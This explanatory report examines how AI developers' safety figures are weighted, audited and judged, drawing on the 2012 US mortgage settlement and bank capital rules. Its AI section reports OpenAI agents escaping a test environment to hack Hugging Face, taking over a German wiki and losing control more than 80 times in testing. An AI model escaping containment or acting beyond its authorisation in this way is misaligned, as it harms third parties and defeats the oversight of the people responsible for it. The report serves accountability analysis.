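# Reporting and verifying AI developers' safety commitments when raw figures come before weighting and audit

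## How a raw figure becomes a finding of compliance

Companies that build advanced AI systems make promises about safety and publish figures that bear on those promises, such as how often a system misbehaved in testing, how many users showed signs of harm, and how capable a new model is. They usually publish a figure before anyone has settled how it should count towards a promise and before anyone outside the company has checked it. At that stage it is a raw figure, a count or measurement exactly as the company reports it, and several more steps are needed to reach a finding that the company kept its promise.

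The process has five steps. First, a company makes a commitment, or a government or court imposes one. Second, the company reports a raw figure. Third, somebody applies the rules that turn the raw figure into one that counts towards the commitment, which is called weighting. Fourth, somebody independent of the company confirms the underlying numbers, and the amount left after weighting and confirmation is the credited figure. Fifth, a person or body with the authority to decide makes the compliance determination, which is the decision on whether the company has met the commitment. The clearest real example is the US mortgage settlement of 2012. In *First Take* (2012), Joseph Smith published five banks' claim to have given borrowers $10.56 billion in relief and warned that nobody could yet measure that sum against the $20 billion they had promised.

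### The commitment

An invented example illustrates all five steps. A developer operates AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and the agents sometimes do things nobody authorised. The developer promises to reduce the harm from its agents by 40% within a year.

The developer has not defined harm. It has not said whether the 40% refers to total harm or harm per task, which matters a great deal when use of the product is growing. It also has not named anyone to decide, at the end of the year, whether it succeeded.

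The promise is also voluntary. The developer wrote it, and no law requires the developer to keep it. A mandated commitment rests on a statute, a regulator's order or a settlement that a court can enforce, and it usually sets the definitions and the penalty as well as the target. The main federal arrangement for AI in the United States is voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House plan built around independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the plan as a continuation of self-regulation.

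A voluntary safety promise can still lead to a lawsuit. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over an episode in July in which its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. The state alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and the suit relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On that theory, the case depends on whether the company's public statements were true, and it matters little whether a safety promise was binding when the company made it. The court has not yet ruled.

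### The raw figure

At the end of the year, the invented developer reports that incidents involving its agents fell from 1,000 to 510. That is a drop of 49%, more than the 40% it promised, and the developer could issue a press release with only that figure.

Even before weighting, a raw incident count depends on what the company classes as an incident and how many incidents it notices. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to a news-agency report recounted in The Business Times (*OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A count of security incidents would therefore have left out the wiki takeover and still been accurate by the company's own definition. Tyler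 Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover such events.

According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. If the allegation is right, anyone who added up the public disclosures would have got too low a number and had no way of knowing it.

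OpenAI now has a procedure for deciding which cases of misalignment to publish. Misalignment is behaviour at odds with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and investigators then assess what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. The procedure does not oblige the company to publish every unusual output, as Gulf News notes in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI released six reports with the procedure and cautioned that they were not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. Because the company selected which cases to publish, their number cannot be used to calculate prevalence, which is the share of users, messages or views (or, for agents, of tasks) in which a harm appears.

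These are all harm figures, which a company promises to bring down. Developers also publish capability figures, which measure what a model can do. For these, a company typically promises to apply stronger safeguards or pause when the figure reaches a certain level, the capability threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a scheme of this kind based on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a lower score is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's internal test and a recent milestone was about 0.76, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

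Severity weights can't correct a figure like perplexity per token, because companies split text into fragments (tokens) of different sizes. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Its models would therefore show a lower perplexity per token and appear closer to any fixed limit than they are. Before a capability figure can count towards a shared commitment, somebody has to convert it into a unit that means the same thing at every company.

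### Weighting

For harm figures, and for most commitments that add up different kinds of thing, the general formula is:

credited figure = sum over categories of (weight × eligible amount), subject to caps

The result is then compared with a target. The eligible amount is the part of the raw figure that meets the commitment's definitions, so it never exceeds the raw figure and is often smaller. The weight is how much one unit of a category counts. A cap limits how much any one category can contribute. For example, if a company owes 100 units of credit and may earn at most 20 through staff training, 60 units' worth of training earns it only 20. Where the commitment is a percentage reduction, as here, the calculation is done once for each year and the target applies to the change between the two totals. Caps suit a sum of good deeds better than a sum of harms, because a cap on serious incidents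 would hide any increase beyond it.

Suppose the invented developer's incidents fall into three classes, and a serious incident counts as much as 25 minor ones.

| Severity | Weight | Incidents, year one | Incidents, year two | Weighted, year one | Weighted, year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 900 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Moderate | 5 | 90 | 90 | 450 | 450 |
| Serious | 25 | 10 | 20 | 250 | 500 |
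| Total | | 1,000 | 510 | 1,600 | 1,350 |

The weighted total falls from 1,600 to 1,350, a drop of 16%, so the developer has missed its target by a wide margin. Minor incidents fell, moderate ones did not change, and serious ones doubled.

The 16% figure depends on the chosen weights, so it is not the true figure any more than 49% is. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the totals are 1,120 and 660, a drop of 41%, and the developer passes. Whether a serious incident should count as much as four minor ones or 25 is a judgement about harm that the incident data can't settle, and whoever makes it after seeing the counts can choose the result. The weights therefore constrain the developer only if it fixes them before the year begins.

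AI developers are some way from sharing such a scale. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI says that the industry has no explicit standard even for which cases to disclose, and that OpenAI plans to work out more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

### Independent confirmation

So far every number in the example comes from the developer. Now an auditor checks a random sample of the agents' logs by hand and compares the findings with the developer's incident list. The developer's detection system turns out to have caught 80% of the true incidents in year one and 60% in year two. This share is called recall. If it fell equally in every severity class, dividing each year's weighted total by that year's recall corrects for the missed incidents. Year one becomes 1,600 / 0.8 = 2,000 and year two becomes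 1,350 / 0.6 = 2,250, so weighted harm rose by 12.5%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about severity classes. Suppose overall recall still fell to 60%, but the detection system kept catching 80% of moderate and serious incidents, and all the additional missed incidents were minor. The corrected total for year two would then be 1,900, and harm would have fallen by 5%. An auditor who reports only overall recall has therefore not established whether harm rose or fell.

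People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of outside check, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, for instance that the developer's records contain 510 incidents. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or an organisation, for instance by setting the agents tasks and observing how often they exceed their instructions. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which ends in a conclusion that the stated information is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. An evaluation need not reach such a conclusion. Monitoring continues the checking after the first examination. In a legal settlement, an appointed monitor often does this and reports on whether the company is complying.

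Much current work at AI companies is evaluation in this sense. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors", Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that their access was very narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Without agreed criteria, the assessors can report findings, which may well be important, but they have no standard by which to pass or fail the company.

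Audits also differ in how much confidence they can support. Accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI. At the lowest, a reviewer spends a few weeks or months testing one system through its ordinary interface and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second level, the review takes at least months, and the reviewer also has access to samples of training and testing logs, records of past incidents and staff from several departments. A reviewer at the lowest level would probably have missed the fall in recall, because finding it requires reading logs. The top two levels aim to rule out deliberate deception, but the January 2026 paper treats neither as feasible yet.

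An audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead, for example if the auditor looked at the flagship product while a riskier system ran elsewhere in the company. The attack on Hugging Face came out of internal testing, so an audit of OpenAI's public products alone would not have covered it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a change of settings or tools can make a finding misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

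Another problem is that an audit can confirm that a company followed its safety policy without showing that the policy's controls work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety policies, gives the technology company G42 only 25% for its promise of independent internal audits, because those audits would verify compliance with G42's own policy.

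### The compliance determination

The auditor of the invented developer can now report that weighted harm rose by 12.5%. This does not yet establish that the developer broke its commitment, because the commitment did not specify whether it meant total harm or harm per task. If the agents carried out twice as many tasks in year two, weighted harm per task fell by 44%, even after the correction for recall, and on that reading the developer succeeded. The same incidents therefore support either finding, and only someone with authority over the meaning of the commitment can decide which reading applies.

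A voluntary commitment may have no one to judge compliance, or the company may supply the judge. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories of the White House plan have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and "will aim to have" an independent committee of each company's own board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Even a conscientious board committee answers to the company whose conduct it is judging. The agreed dates also allow the companies to hire the auditor a month before they must have minimum standards for their internal controls in place.

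A court is independent but may be deciding a different question. In the California case, the judge will consider whether OpenAI broke state law, and the state is seeking monetary damages and an order to stop the conduct. Neither side has asked for a ruling on whether the company met a numerical safety target, because no such target exists.

### Publishing before the figures are final

If an AI company waits for the weighting and the audit before publishing a figure, it will often publish too late. An audit at the second assurance level takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. People whose systems an agent has entered need to know sooner. OpenAI's disclosure procedure reflects this. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, and it may issue a first notice before an investigation is complete,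 as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. It favours publication even when the significance of an incident is uncertain. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, have no fixed deadline, though they may be the ones outsiders most need to hear about.

Early figures also let outsiders check a developer's claims. California could call the number 80 higher than OpenAI's disclosures only because there were disclosures to compare it with. Third parties reported several of OpenAI's incidents before the company acknowledged them, and each such case makes its next count harder to believe.

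The drawback is that people repeat a raw figure without its qualifications, as happened with the number 80. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* relayed it as the attorney general's statement that the Hugging Face incident was just one of 80 showing a "loss of control". That statement groups OpenAI's most serious known breach with some 79 other events about which, by California's account, the company has provided little information. Those events may be nearly as bad, or they may be trivial. The figure comes with no severity scale and no count of how many tests the agents ran.

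Headlines of this kind can also be unfair to a company that has improved its detection. If a developer's agents behave exactly as they did last year but its recall in detecting incidents rises from 60% to 80%, it will report a third more incidents.

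## The US mortgage settlement of 2012: gross relief and credited relief

The National Mortgage Settlement went through all five steps in public, and more than 18 months passed between the first raw figure and the final credited one. It began when federal agencies and the attorneys general of 49 states accused five large mortgage servicers of improper practices. The five were Ally (with its mortgage company, ResCap), Bank of America, Citi, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. A servicer collects the monthly payments on home loans and deals with borrowers who fall behind. It may own a loan or handle it for an outside investor, and the settlement counted the two kinds of loan differently.

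Each company signed its own agreement, which a federal court entered as a judgment in April 2012. The United States District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Judgment* (2012), for example, required Bank of America, which did not admit the allegations, to give borrowers $7.63 billion of relief, plus $948 million through cheaper refinancing. The five companies' obligations add up to $19.1 billion, often rounded to $20 billion. The companies also paid governments about $5 billion directly and accepted 304 rules on how to treat borrowers. The parties chose Joseph Smith as Monitor, and the court confirmed him. His job was to decide how much of the relief counted toward the companies' obligations.

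### Four gross totals and one credited total

In August 2012, Smith chose to release the $10.56 billion total to inform the public. His first required reports to the court were not due until spring 2013, and the companies had given him their early figures voluntarily. Along with his warning about the $20 billion, he said that neither he nor anyone working for him had audited the total. *Continued Progress* (Smith, 2012) repeated the warning in November beside a total of $26.11 billion, and the Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Fact Sheet* (2013) did so in May 2013 beside a total of $50.63 billion. In August 2013, the Center for Responsible Lending's *Analysis of Recent Reports from the Monitor of the National Mortgage Settlement* (2013) broke down the last gross total, $51.33 billion.

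All four totals cover all five servicers and start on 1 March 2012, but they do not count the same things.

| Published | Relief up to | Gross total | Trial modifications included | Refinancing savings counted | Total without trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 30 June 2012 | $10.56bn | None | One year | $10.56bn |
| November 2012 | 30 September 2012 | $26.11bn | $4.19bn | One year × 7.85 | $21.92bn |
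| May 2013 | 31 March 2013 | $50.63bn | $1.97bn | One year × 7.85 | $48.66bn |
| August 2013 | 30 June 2013 | $51.33bn | $0.15bn | One year × 7.85 | $51.18bn |

A trial modification is a provisional cut in a borrower's debt or payments that becomes permanent only if the borrower keeps up the new payments. In August 2012 Smith left about $3 billion of active trials out of the total. In November he included them and began counting refinancing savings over the life of the loan. The headline figure therefore grew to 2.5 times its August level in three months, while relief measured the August way slightly less than doubled. Between the last two totals, the headline figure understated the growth in completed relief. It rose by only $0.7 billion, while completed relief rose by about $2.5 billion, because most of the trials had by then either become permanent or ended.

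Anyone who ignored the warning and divided the gross figure by $20 billion would have concluded that the servicers were more than halfway to the target after four months and well past it after seven. The trade press mostly repeated the gross figure. National Mortgage Professional's *National Mortgage Settlement Totals Around $51.33 Billion In Consumer Relief* (2013) presents it as the settlement's total in the headline, although the article mentions that it includes active trials. Officials were no more careful. In March 2013 Tom Miller, Iowa's attorney general and a main negotiator of the settlement, published an article in American Banker titled "Mortgage Settlement Is Beating Goals, Proving Doubters Wrong". At that point Smith had credited relief only to ResCap, which owed about 1% of the money.

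Credited figures for the four big banks came out in October 2013 and covered relief only up to the end of 2012. The Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Fact Sheet* (2013), published that month, explained why they were so much smaller than the totals already published. Smith filed his final crediting reports in March 2014, which put the credited total at $20.7 billion, about 8% more than the $19.1 billion the servicers owed. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Servicers Exceeded Relief Targets* nevertheless reported that principal reduction and refinancing had "far exceeded" the requirement, a description that fits the gross amounts but overstates the 8% margin.

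Dividing $20.7 billion by $51.33 billion gives about 40 cents of credit per gross dollar. Leaving out the remaining trials hardly changes this ratio, and ResCap is too small to affect it much. The ratio is approximate because the credited total includes a bonus for speed and the gross total may include relief that a bank never submitted for credit. A bank that had met its target had little reason to submit more. The ratio would also have been a poor forecasting tool. By June 2013, Bank of America had reported about $3.30 of gross relief for every dollar it owed and Wells Fargo about $1.80, so an outsider could not have used a single conversion rate to work out how much of its obligation either bank had met.

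### How a dollar of relief became credit

Exhibit D-1, a schedule attached to each judgment, listed the credit rates. They ranged from a dollar of credit per dollar of relief down to five cents for some kinds of forbearance (letting a borrower postpone payments). Smith (2013), in *Monitor's Interim Consumer Relief Report Regarding Defendant CitiMortgage, Inc*, counted 20 types of transaction, each with its own conditions. The rate depended on the kind of relief, how far behind the borrower was, the size of the loan compared with the value of the house, and whether the servicer owned the loan.

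A first lien is the main mortgage on a house, and a second lien is an additional loan secured on the same house, which gets paid only after the first. In a short sale, the borrower sells the house for less than the debt and the lender accepts the loss. In a deed in lieu of foreclosure, the borrower hands the house over to the lender. The Monitor grouped short sales and deeds in lieu together.

The following mix is invented, but the rates are those that Smith and the Center for Responsible Lending report from the schedule.

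| Relief | Gross ($m) | Rate | Credit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-lien debt forgiven, servicer's own loans | 20 | 1.00 | 20.0 |
| First-lien debt forgiven, investors' loans | 10 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| Second-lien debt forgiven, borrower up to date or nearly so | 5 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Second-lien debt forgiven, at least 180 days late | 15 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| Short sales, servicer's own loans | 30 | 0.45 | 13.5 |
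| Short sales, investors' loans | 20 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100 | | 48.0 |

The $5 million of healthy second liens earns three times as much credit as the $15 million of badly overdue ones. A lender loses little by forgiving a second lien that is six months late, because it had little hope of collecting.

The first row applies to loans of no more than 175% of the house's value. For debt above that threshold, the credit fell to 50 cents on the dollar, presumably because the lender would probably never have recovered it.

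A servicer received 25% extra credit for forgiving first-lien or second-lien debt, or for refinancing, by 28 February 2013. If the invented servicer did all this work in the first year, the $30.5 million of credit in the first four rows would grow by $7.6 million, raising its total credit to $55.6 million. Its short sales would receive no extra credit.

Given the bonus and the range of rates, $100 million of gross relief could earn anywhere from $5 million to $125 million of credit. Without a breakdown, readers can therefore learn very little about progress from a gross total.

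The settlement set minimum and maximum shares for some types of relief. At least 30% of a servicer's credit, excluding refinancing, had to come from forgiving first-lien debt, and at least 60% from forgiving first- and second-lien debt combined. Extra refinancing could lower these minimums by 2.5 and 10 percentage points, respectively. No more than 12.5% could come from forgiving amounts that an earlier modification had only postponed, 12% from anti-blight measures such as demolishing empty houses, 10% from waiving the debt left over after a foreclosure or sale, and 5% from cash to help people move out. The invented mix passes, since about 64% of its credit before the bonus comes from first and second liens.

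Refinancing had a formula of its own:

credit = cut in interest rate × unpaid balance × multiplier

The multiplier depended on how long the lower rate would last, and its weighted average across the servicers was 7.85. By September 2012 the average refinanced loan had a balance of $210,398 and a rate cut of 2.34 percentage points. That saved the borrower about $4,920 a year, or roughly $38,600 of relief after applying the multiplier. The August 2012 total would have counted only one year's saving for the same loan. Neither figure is wrong, but most of the larger one is savings the borrower had not yet received.

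A servicer that missed its target after three years also had to pay 125% of the shortfall, or 140% if it had failed to complete three quarters of its obligation within two years. A servicer that owed $100 million and earned $90 million of credit would pay $12.5 million or $14 million. The banks knew from the first day that paying the penalty would cost more than forgiving the same amount of debt at the full rate.

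The first gross total was misleading because most of it was relief credited at low rates. Short sales and deeds in lieu made up $8.67 billion of the $10.56 billion August total, or 82%. At 20 to 45 cents on the dollar, they would have earned between $1.7 billion and $3.9 billion in credit. These two rates may not cover every case, because Citi claimed $238 million of credit for $432 million of short sales and deeds in lieu in 2012, an average of 55 cents. Even at Citi's average, converting the $8.67 billion to credit would have reduced it by nearly half.

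Timing also raised the share of short sales in the early figures. A first-lien modification earned credit only after the borrower had paid on it for three months, and the August total covered only the first four months of the programme. A short sale counted once it closed. As trials turned into permanent modifications, short sales and deeds in lieu fell to 6% of the relief reported for the first quarter of 2013 and to just over 40% of the final gross total. Anyone who projected from the first four months would have misjudged both the amount of credit and the kind of help borrowers would get.

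The minimum shares also limited short sales, which had no cap of their own. Because 60% of the roughly $17 billion due outside refinancing was reserved for first and second liens, short sales could supply at most 40%, or about $6.8 billion. The Center for Responsible Lending estimated that the final $20.9 billion of short sales was worth between $4.2 billion and $9.4 billion in credit. It concluded that this amount probably fell within the limit, though the top of its range exceeds it.

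The Center's other attempt to convert gross figures had a similar problem. It estimated the credit for first liens using what it called the lowest rates, 50 cents on the dollar throughout, and got $5.2 billion, just above the required $5.1 billion. But $1.5 billion of that relief had a rate of 40 cents, which lowers the estimate to about $5.05 billion. Any loans belonging to investors would lower it further, while the first-year bonus would raise it. The Center was probably right that the servicers had met this minimum, but it could not establish that from the gross totals, even with the rate schedule.

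### Who checked the figures

Each servicer's internal review group tested claims for credit before the Monitor saw them. The group consisted of employees and contractors who did no mortgage servicing and reported to executives outside that business. Citi's group had more than 50 people, some from a consulting firm.

The accounting firm BDO then repeated the group's tests for the Monitor. Smith had invited 46 firms to apply for this role and received 23 proposals. Five secondary firms, one for each servicer, worked mainly on a separate question, whether the servicers followed the 304 rules on treating borrowers. They examined how each internal review group had measured compliance on 29 metrics, and BDO reviewed their work. Four of the five servicers had failed at least one metric by the summer of 2013. A servicer that failed had the right to correct the problem, and if it did, its only sanction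 was having to compensate the borrowers it had harmed.

Smith decided whether the evidence supported the credit and filed his findings with the court. Before filing, he had to discuss them with the servicer, which could attach written comments, and with the Monitoring Committee. The committee represented the state attorneys general, state financial regulators and two federal departments. It could object to the work plan, which set out every test in advance. The court settled disputes, and no one could enforce the judgment anywhere else.

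Citi's case shows what the checks could catch. In February 2013 its internal review group certified $1.456 billion of credit for relief to the end of 2012, covering 47,854 loans. The group had divided the loans into four categories and drawn a random sample from each, 1,275 loans in all. The work plan specified 99% confidence, an expected error rate of 2.5% and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The textbook formula for a sample size gives

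n = z² × p(1 − p) / e² = 2.326² × 0.025 × 0.975 / 0.02² ≈ 330

where z is the value for 99% confidence in a one-sided test, p the expected error rate and e the margin. A standard correction for small populations brings this down to 318 for the 8,944 first-lien modifications, which is exactly the number the group tested.

For each sampled loan, the reviewers checked whether it qualified and recalculated the credit. Testing a first-lien modification could take more than 30 steps. If the credit claimed for a sample exceeded the recalculated amount by no more than 2%, the whole category counted as correct under the work plan. Citi could therefore have overclaimed by about $29 million and still passed.

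BDO retested the same 1,275 loans and disagreed with Citi's internal review group only about second liens. In the sample of 325 second liens, the internal group had found an overstatement of 0.09%, while BDO found 3.04%. Almost all of the difference came from two loans that were at least 180 days overdue. Citi's software reset the number of days overdue to zero when the bank wrote off a loan for accounting purposes, so the two loans received credit at too high a rate, an overstatement of about $140,500 in total. The review group then withdrew all $282 million of the second-lien credit it had certified until the bank could correct every affected loan and submit the category for a new test. Excluding refinancing, the withdrawal reduced Citi's claimed credit from 66% to 46% of what it owed.

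BDO did well here, but it also had some luck. Without those two loans, the second-lien sample would have matched the claim almost to the dollar. If 2 in every 325 loans had errors of this kind, about one in seven random samples of 325 loans would contain none. The sample-size formula is based on the share of loans with an error, but the pass mark was based on dollars, and a few large loans can change a dollar total substantially.

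The internal group had also worked at 99% confidence and had sampled the same two loans, but it accepted the wrong number of days. A confidence level accounts only for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, not for errors in a record that both the company and its reviewers rely on. An AI developer would have the same problem if its internal reviewers relied on its incident detector.

Citi had also made promises that earned it no credit, including not to discriminate against protected groups of borrowers or disfavour particular regions. Smith and BDO checked these by interviewing two Citi managers and comparing their answers with the results of the loan tests. Smith concluded that he had "no reason to believe" Citi had broken the promises. This finding about who received the help is much weaker than one based on a recalculated sum.

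The servicers paid for all this from corporate funds, including the fees of Smith and every firm he hired. Companies that pay their own auditors have obtained flattering results elsewhere, notably in factory pollution audits. All five servicers also had to agree to the choice of BDO, and each had to agree to the secondary firm that would examine it. A servicer and the Monitor could waive a conflict of interest by written agreement.

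Several rules guarded against capture. Smith drew up the annual budget himself, and a servicer that thought a fee unreasonable had to ask the court to reduce it. He could not work for any of the parties for two years after his appointment ended. The ban on individual professionals lasted one year and applied to the servicer they had examined. If an internal review group proved unreliable, Smith could have others redo its metric work. A servicer could veto a firm only before the work began, so it could not dismiss one for an unwelcome result. Citi had accepted BDO and was paying for its work, yet BDO's finding removed nearly a fifth of the credit Citi had claimed.

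### Objections to what counted

Critics objected most to short sales, because the borrower still loses the home. The Center for Responsible Lending, which broadly defended the settlement, agreed that a modification that keeps a family in its house is better, but replied that the realistic alternative to a short sale was often foreclosure. A short sale lets people move without debt collectors pursuing them and spares the neighbourhood an empty building. By June 2013, 393,742 borrowers had received help intended to keep them in their homes, more than twice the 184,397 who had gone through a short sale or handed over the house. Miller predicted that the servicers would not need the credit from short sales. The crediting rates already reflected the objection to some extent, since a short sale on a servicer's own loan earned less than half as much credit as the best kind of forgiveness.

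Second liens drew a sharper complaint. Servicers had cancelled $14.9 billion of them and modified only $0.4 billion. Critics asked whether a bank should earn credit for cancelling a second loan when the servicer of the main mortgage foreclosed at the same time or soon afterwards, leaving the borrower without a home. The Center answered that the oldest debts earned only ten cents of credit on the dollar, that cancelling them could make an ordinary sale possible, and that it ended harassment by collectors. It also said that all five servicers had passed the test for wrongly refusing modifications, with error rates within the permitted 5%. But the Center acknowledged that this test did not cover how decisions on first and second liens interacted, so the complaint remains largely unanswered. Publishing how many of the cancelled second liens were on homes lost to foreclosure would have settled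 the question.

The rates also measured at least two things at once. Forgiving $10,000 of first-lien debt helps a borrower equally whoever owns the loan, yet it earned a bank up to $10,000 of credit if the bank owned the loan and $4,500 if an investor did. This is probably because the investor bears the loss on its own loans, and the governments wanted the banks to pay. That aim is sensible for a settlement, but it means the $20.7 billion does not measure how much borrowers gained. Whoever sets severity weights for AI incidents likewise needs to decide in advance whether the weights represent harm to the public or effort by the company.

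The crediting rules also did not compare a bank's relief with its earlier practice or otherwise account for what it would have done without the settlement. Lenders agree to short sales and write off hopeless loans in ordinary times, and relief counted from 1 March 2012, five weeks before the judgments took effect. Low credit rates for overdue second liens reduced, but did not remove, the reward for cancelling debts that were already nearly worthless. A servicer could therefore meet its obligation while changing its behaviour much less than its credited relief implied.

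Borrowers had little control over the relief. The banks chose whom to help, within limits. For instance, at least 85% of the first-lien modifications on occupied homes had to be for loans no larger than the ceiling for federally backed mortgages, which was $729,750 for a single home. People who had lost a house to foreclosure between 2008 and 2011 could claim a cash payment from a separate fund of about $1.5 billion. But individual homeowners were not parties to the agreements and could not sue to enforce them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement* (2014).

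Borrowers could complain to the Monitor, Smith, who had received more than 3,000 submissions by November 2012, most of them about loan modifications, customer service and paperwork. He looked for patterns in them because a pattern of harmful violations allowed him to propose new metrics.

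## Bank capital and factory pollution: who sets the weights and who pays the auditor

The mortgage servicers could not choose their own credit rates, because the settlement listed them in a schedule. Bank capital rules give firms more freedom. With a supervisor's approval, a large bank may estimate how risky its own loans are, and the estimate helps determine how much capital it needs. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the government set the pollution limits, but each factory hired and paid the auditor who measured its emissions.

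### Risk-weighted assets

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets, but they count a safe loan for less than a risky one:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

risk-weighted assets = sum over loans of (risk weight × amount)

Suppose a bank has 100 of mortgages and 3.5 of capital. At a risk weight of 35%, its risk-weighted assets are 35 and its capital ratio is 10%. At 25%, they are 25 and the ratio is 14%. The bank looks much stronger at the lower weight, although it has the same loans and the same capital to cover losses on them. If the regulator requires a ratio of 8%, the bank needs 2.8 of capital at the higher weight and 2.0 at the lower one.

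*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) describes two ways a bank can arrive at the weight. Under the standardised approach, the rulebook assigns a weight according to the type of borrower, an external credit rating or the size of a loan relative to the property's value. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank uses its own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, the share of the loan the bank would then lose (the loss given default) and the amount the borrower would owe at that point. In a "foundation" version for loans to companies and banks, the bank estimates only the probability of default, and the supervisor supplies the other two figures.

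A formula in the rules converts the estimates into a risk weight. The weight is proportional to the loss given default, so a bank that lowers this estimate from 21% to 15% cuts a 35% weight to 25%.

Supervisors had good reasons to let banks estimate their own risks. A bank that knows its borrowers can measure risk more finely than a rulebook allows, and the prospect of lower capital requirements encourages it to build proper systems to do so. Uniform weights can also mislead when two banks run very different businesses. But a bank gains from a low estimate whether or not the estimate is right.

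### The same borrowers at 32 banks

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, investigated how much the weights depended on which bank estimated them. Among 67 large banks, the average credit-risk weight ranged from 11% to 62%, according to its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). Much of this variation, up to three quarters, came from real differences in what the banks held.

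To isolate the rest, the Committee gave 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported estimates only for the borrowers it was exposed to, so these were likely the numbers it used in practice.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. For many of the governments, the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss given default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks assigned one fixed value to most of the portfolio, and that value differed from bank to bank.

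The Committee then assumed that every bank reported a capital ratio of 10% and recalculated each ratio using the median risk weights of the whole group. For 22 of the 32 banks, the new ratio was within one percentage point of 10%. The lowest was 7.8% and the highest was 11.8%. Two banks that both reported 10% could therefore differ by four percentage points under the same risk weights.

Of the ten banks that moved by more than a point, only two went down. The other eight had applied stricter weights than their peers, which suggests that not every bank lowers its risk estimates to save capital. But the median is only a benchmark, and if most banks err in the same direction, the median will be wrong too. The Committee acknowledged that nobody knew the true level of risk.

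The calculation also applied each bank's deviation only to loans to governments, banks and companies, which made up about 40% of the participants' risk-weighted assets for credit. Applying the deviations to all their lending produced larger gaps, but the Committee advised caution about those results because a bank with low weights for one type of borrower did not always have low weights for another.

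Much of the disagreement arose because governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had little loss data and filled the gaps with judgement. Definitions of default also differed. About half of the jurisdictions let some retail and public-sector borrowers fall up to 180 days behind, rather than 90, before counting them as defaulted. AI developers also face scarce data and differing definitions when they rate rare, serious incidents.

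The European Central Bank later produced better evidence that banks' models tended to err in the banks' favour. Between 2016 and 2021, it reviewed internal models at the banks it supervises and made more than 5,000 findings. Arnal and Lannoo report that the review raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% on the models it covered. If the models had erred equally in both directions, the corrections should have roughly cancelled out. The supervisor's extra caution may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

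### The output floor

The Basel Committee's main answer to the remaining variation was the output floor, which it agreed in 2017. A bank may still use its models, but its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give:

risk-weighted assets = max(total from approved methods, 72.5% × standardised total)

In the Committee's own example, a bank's approved methods give a total of 76 and the standardised approach gives 140. The floor is 101.5, so the bank must use that instead of 76. With a required ratio of 8%, it needs 8.12 of capital, compared with 6.08 under its approved methods alone and 11.2 under the standardised approach alone.

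The floor leaves room for a bank's model to be quite optimistic. Suppose the standardised weight for the mortgages in the earlier example is 35% and the bank's model gives 25%. The floor raises the weight to about 25.4%, and the reported ratio falls from 14% to 13.8%. A bank can report a ratio up to 38% higher than the standardised approach would give, because 1 / 0.725 is about 1.38. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a bank can give one group of loans a very low weight without triggering the floor if its other weights are high enough.

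The European Union is introducing the floor in stages. The table applies the EU percentages to the Committee's example.

| Year | Floor | Floor × 140 | Total the bank must use | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 70.0 | 76.0 | 6.08 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77.0 | 77.0 | 6.16 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84.0 | 84.0 | 6.72 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91.0 | 91.0 | 7.28 |
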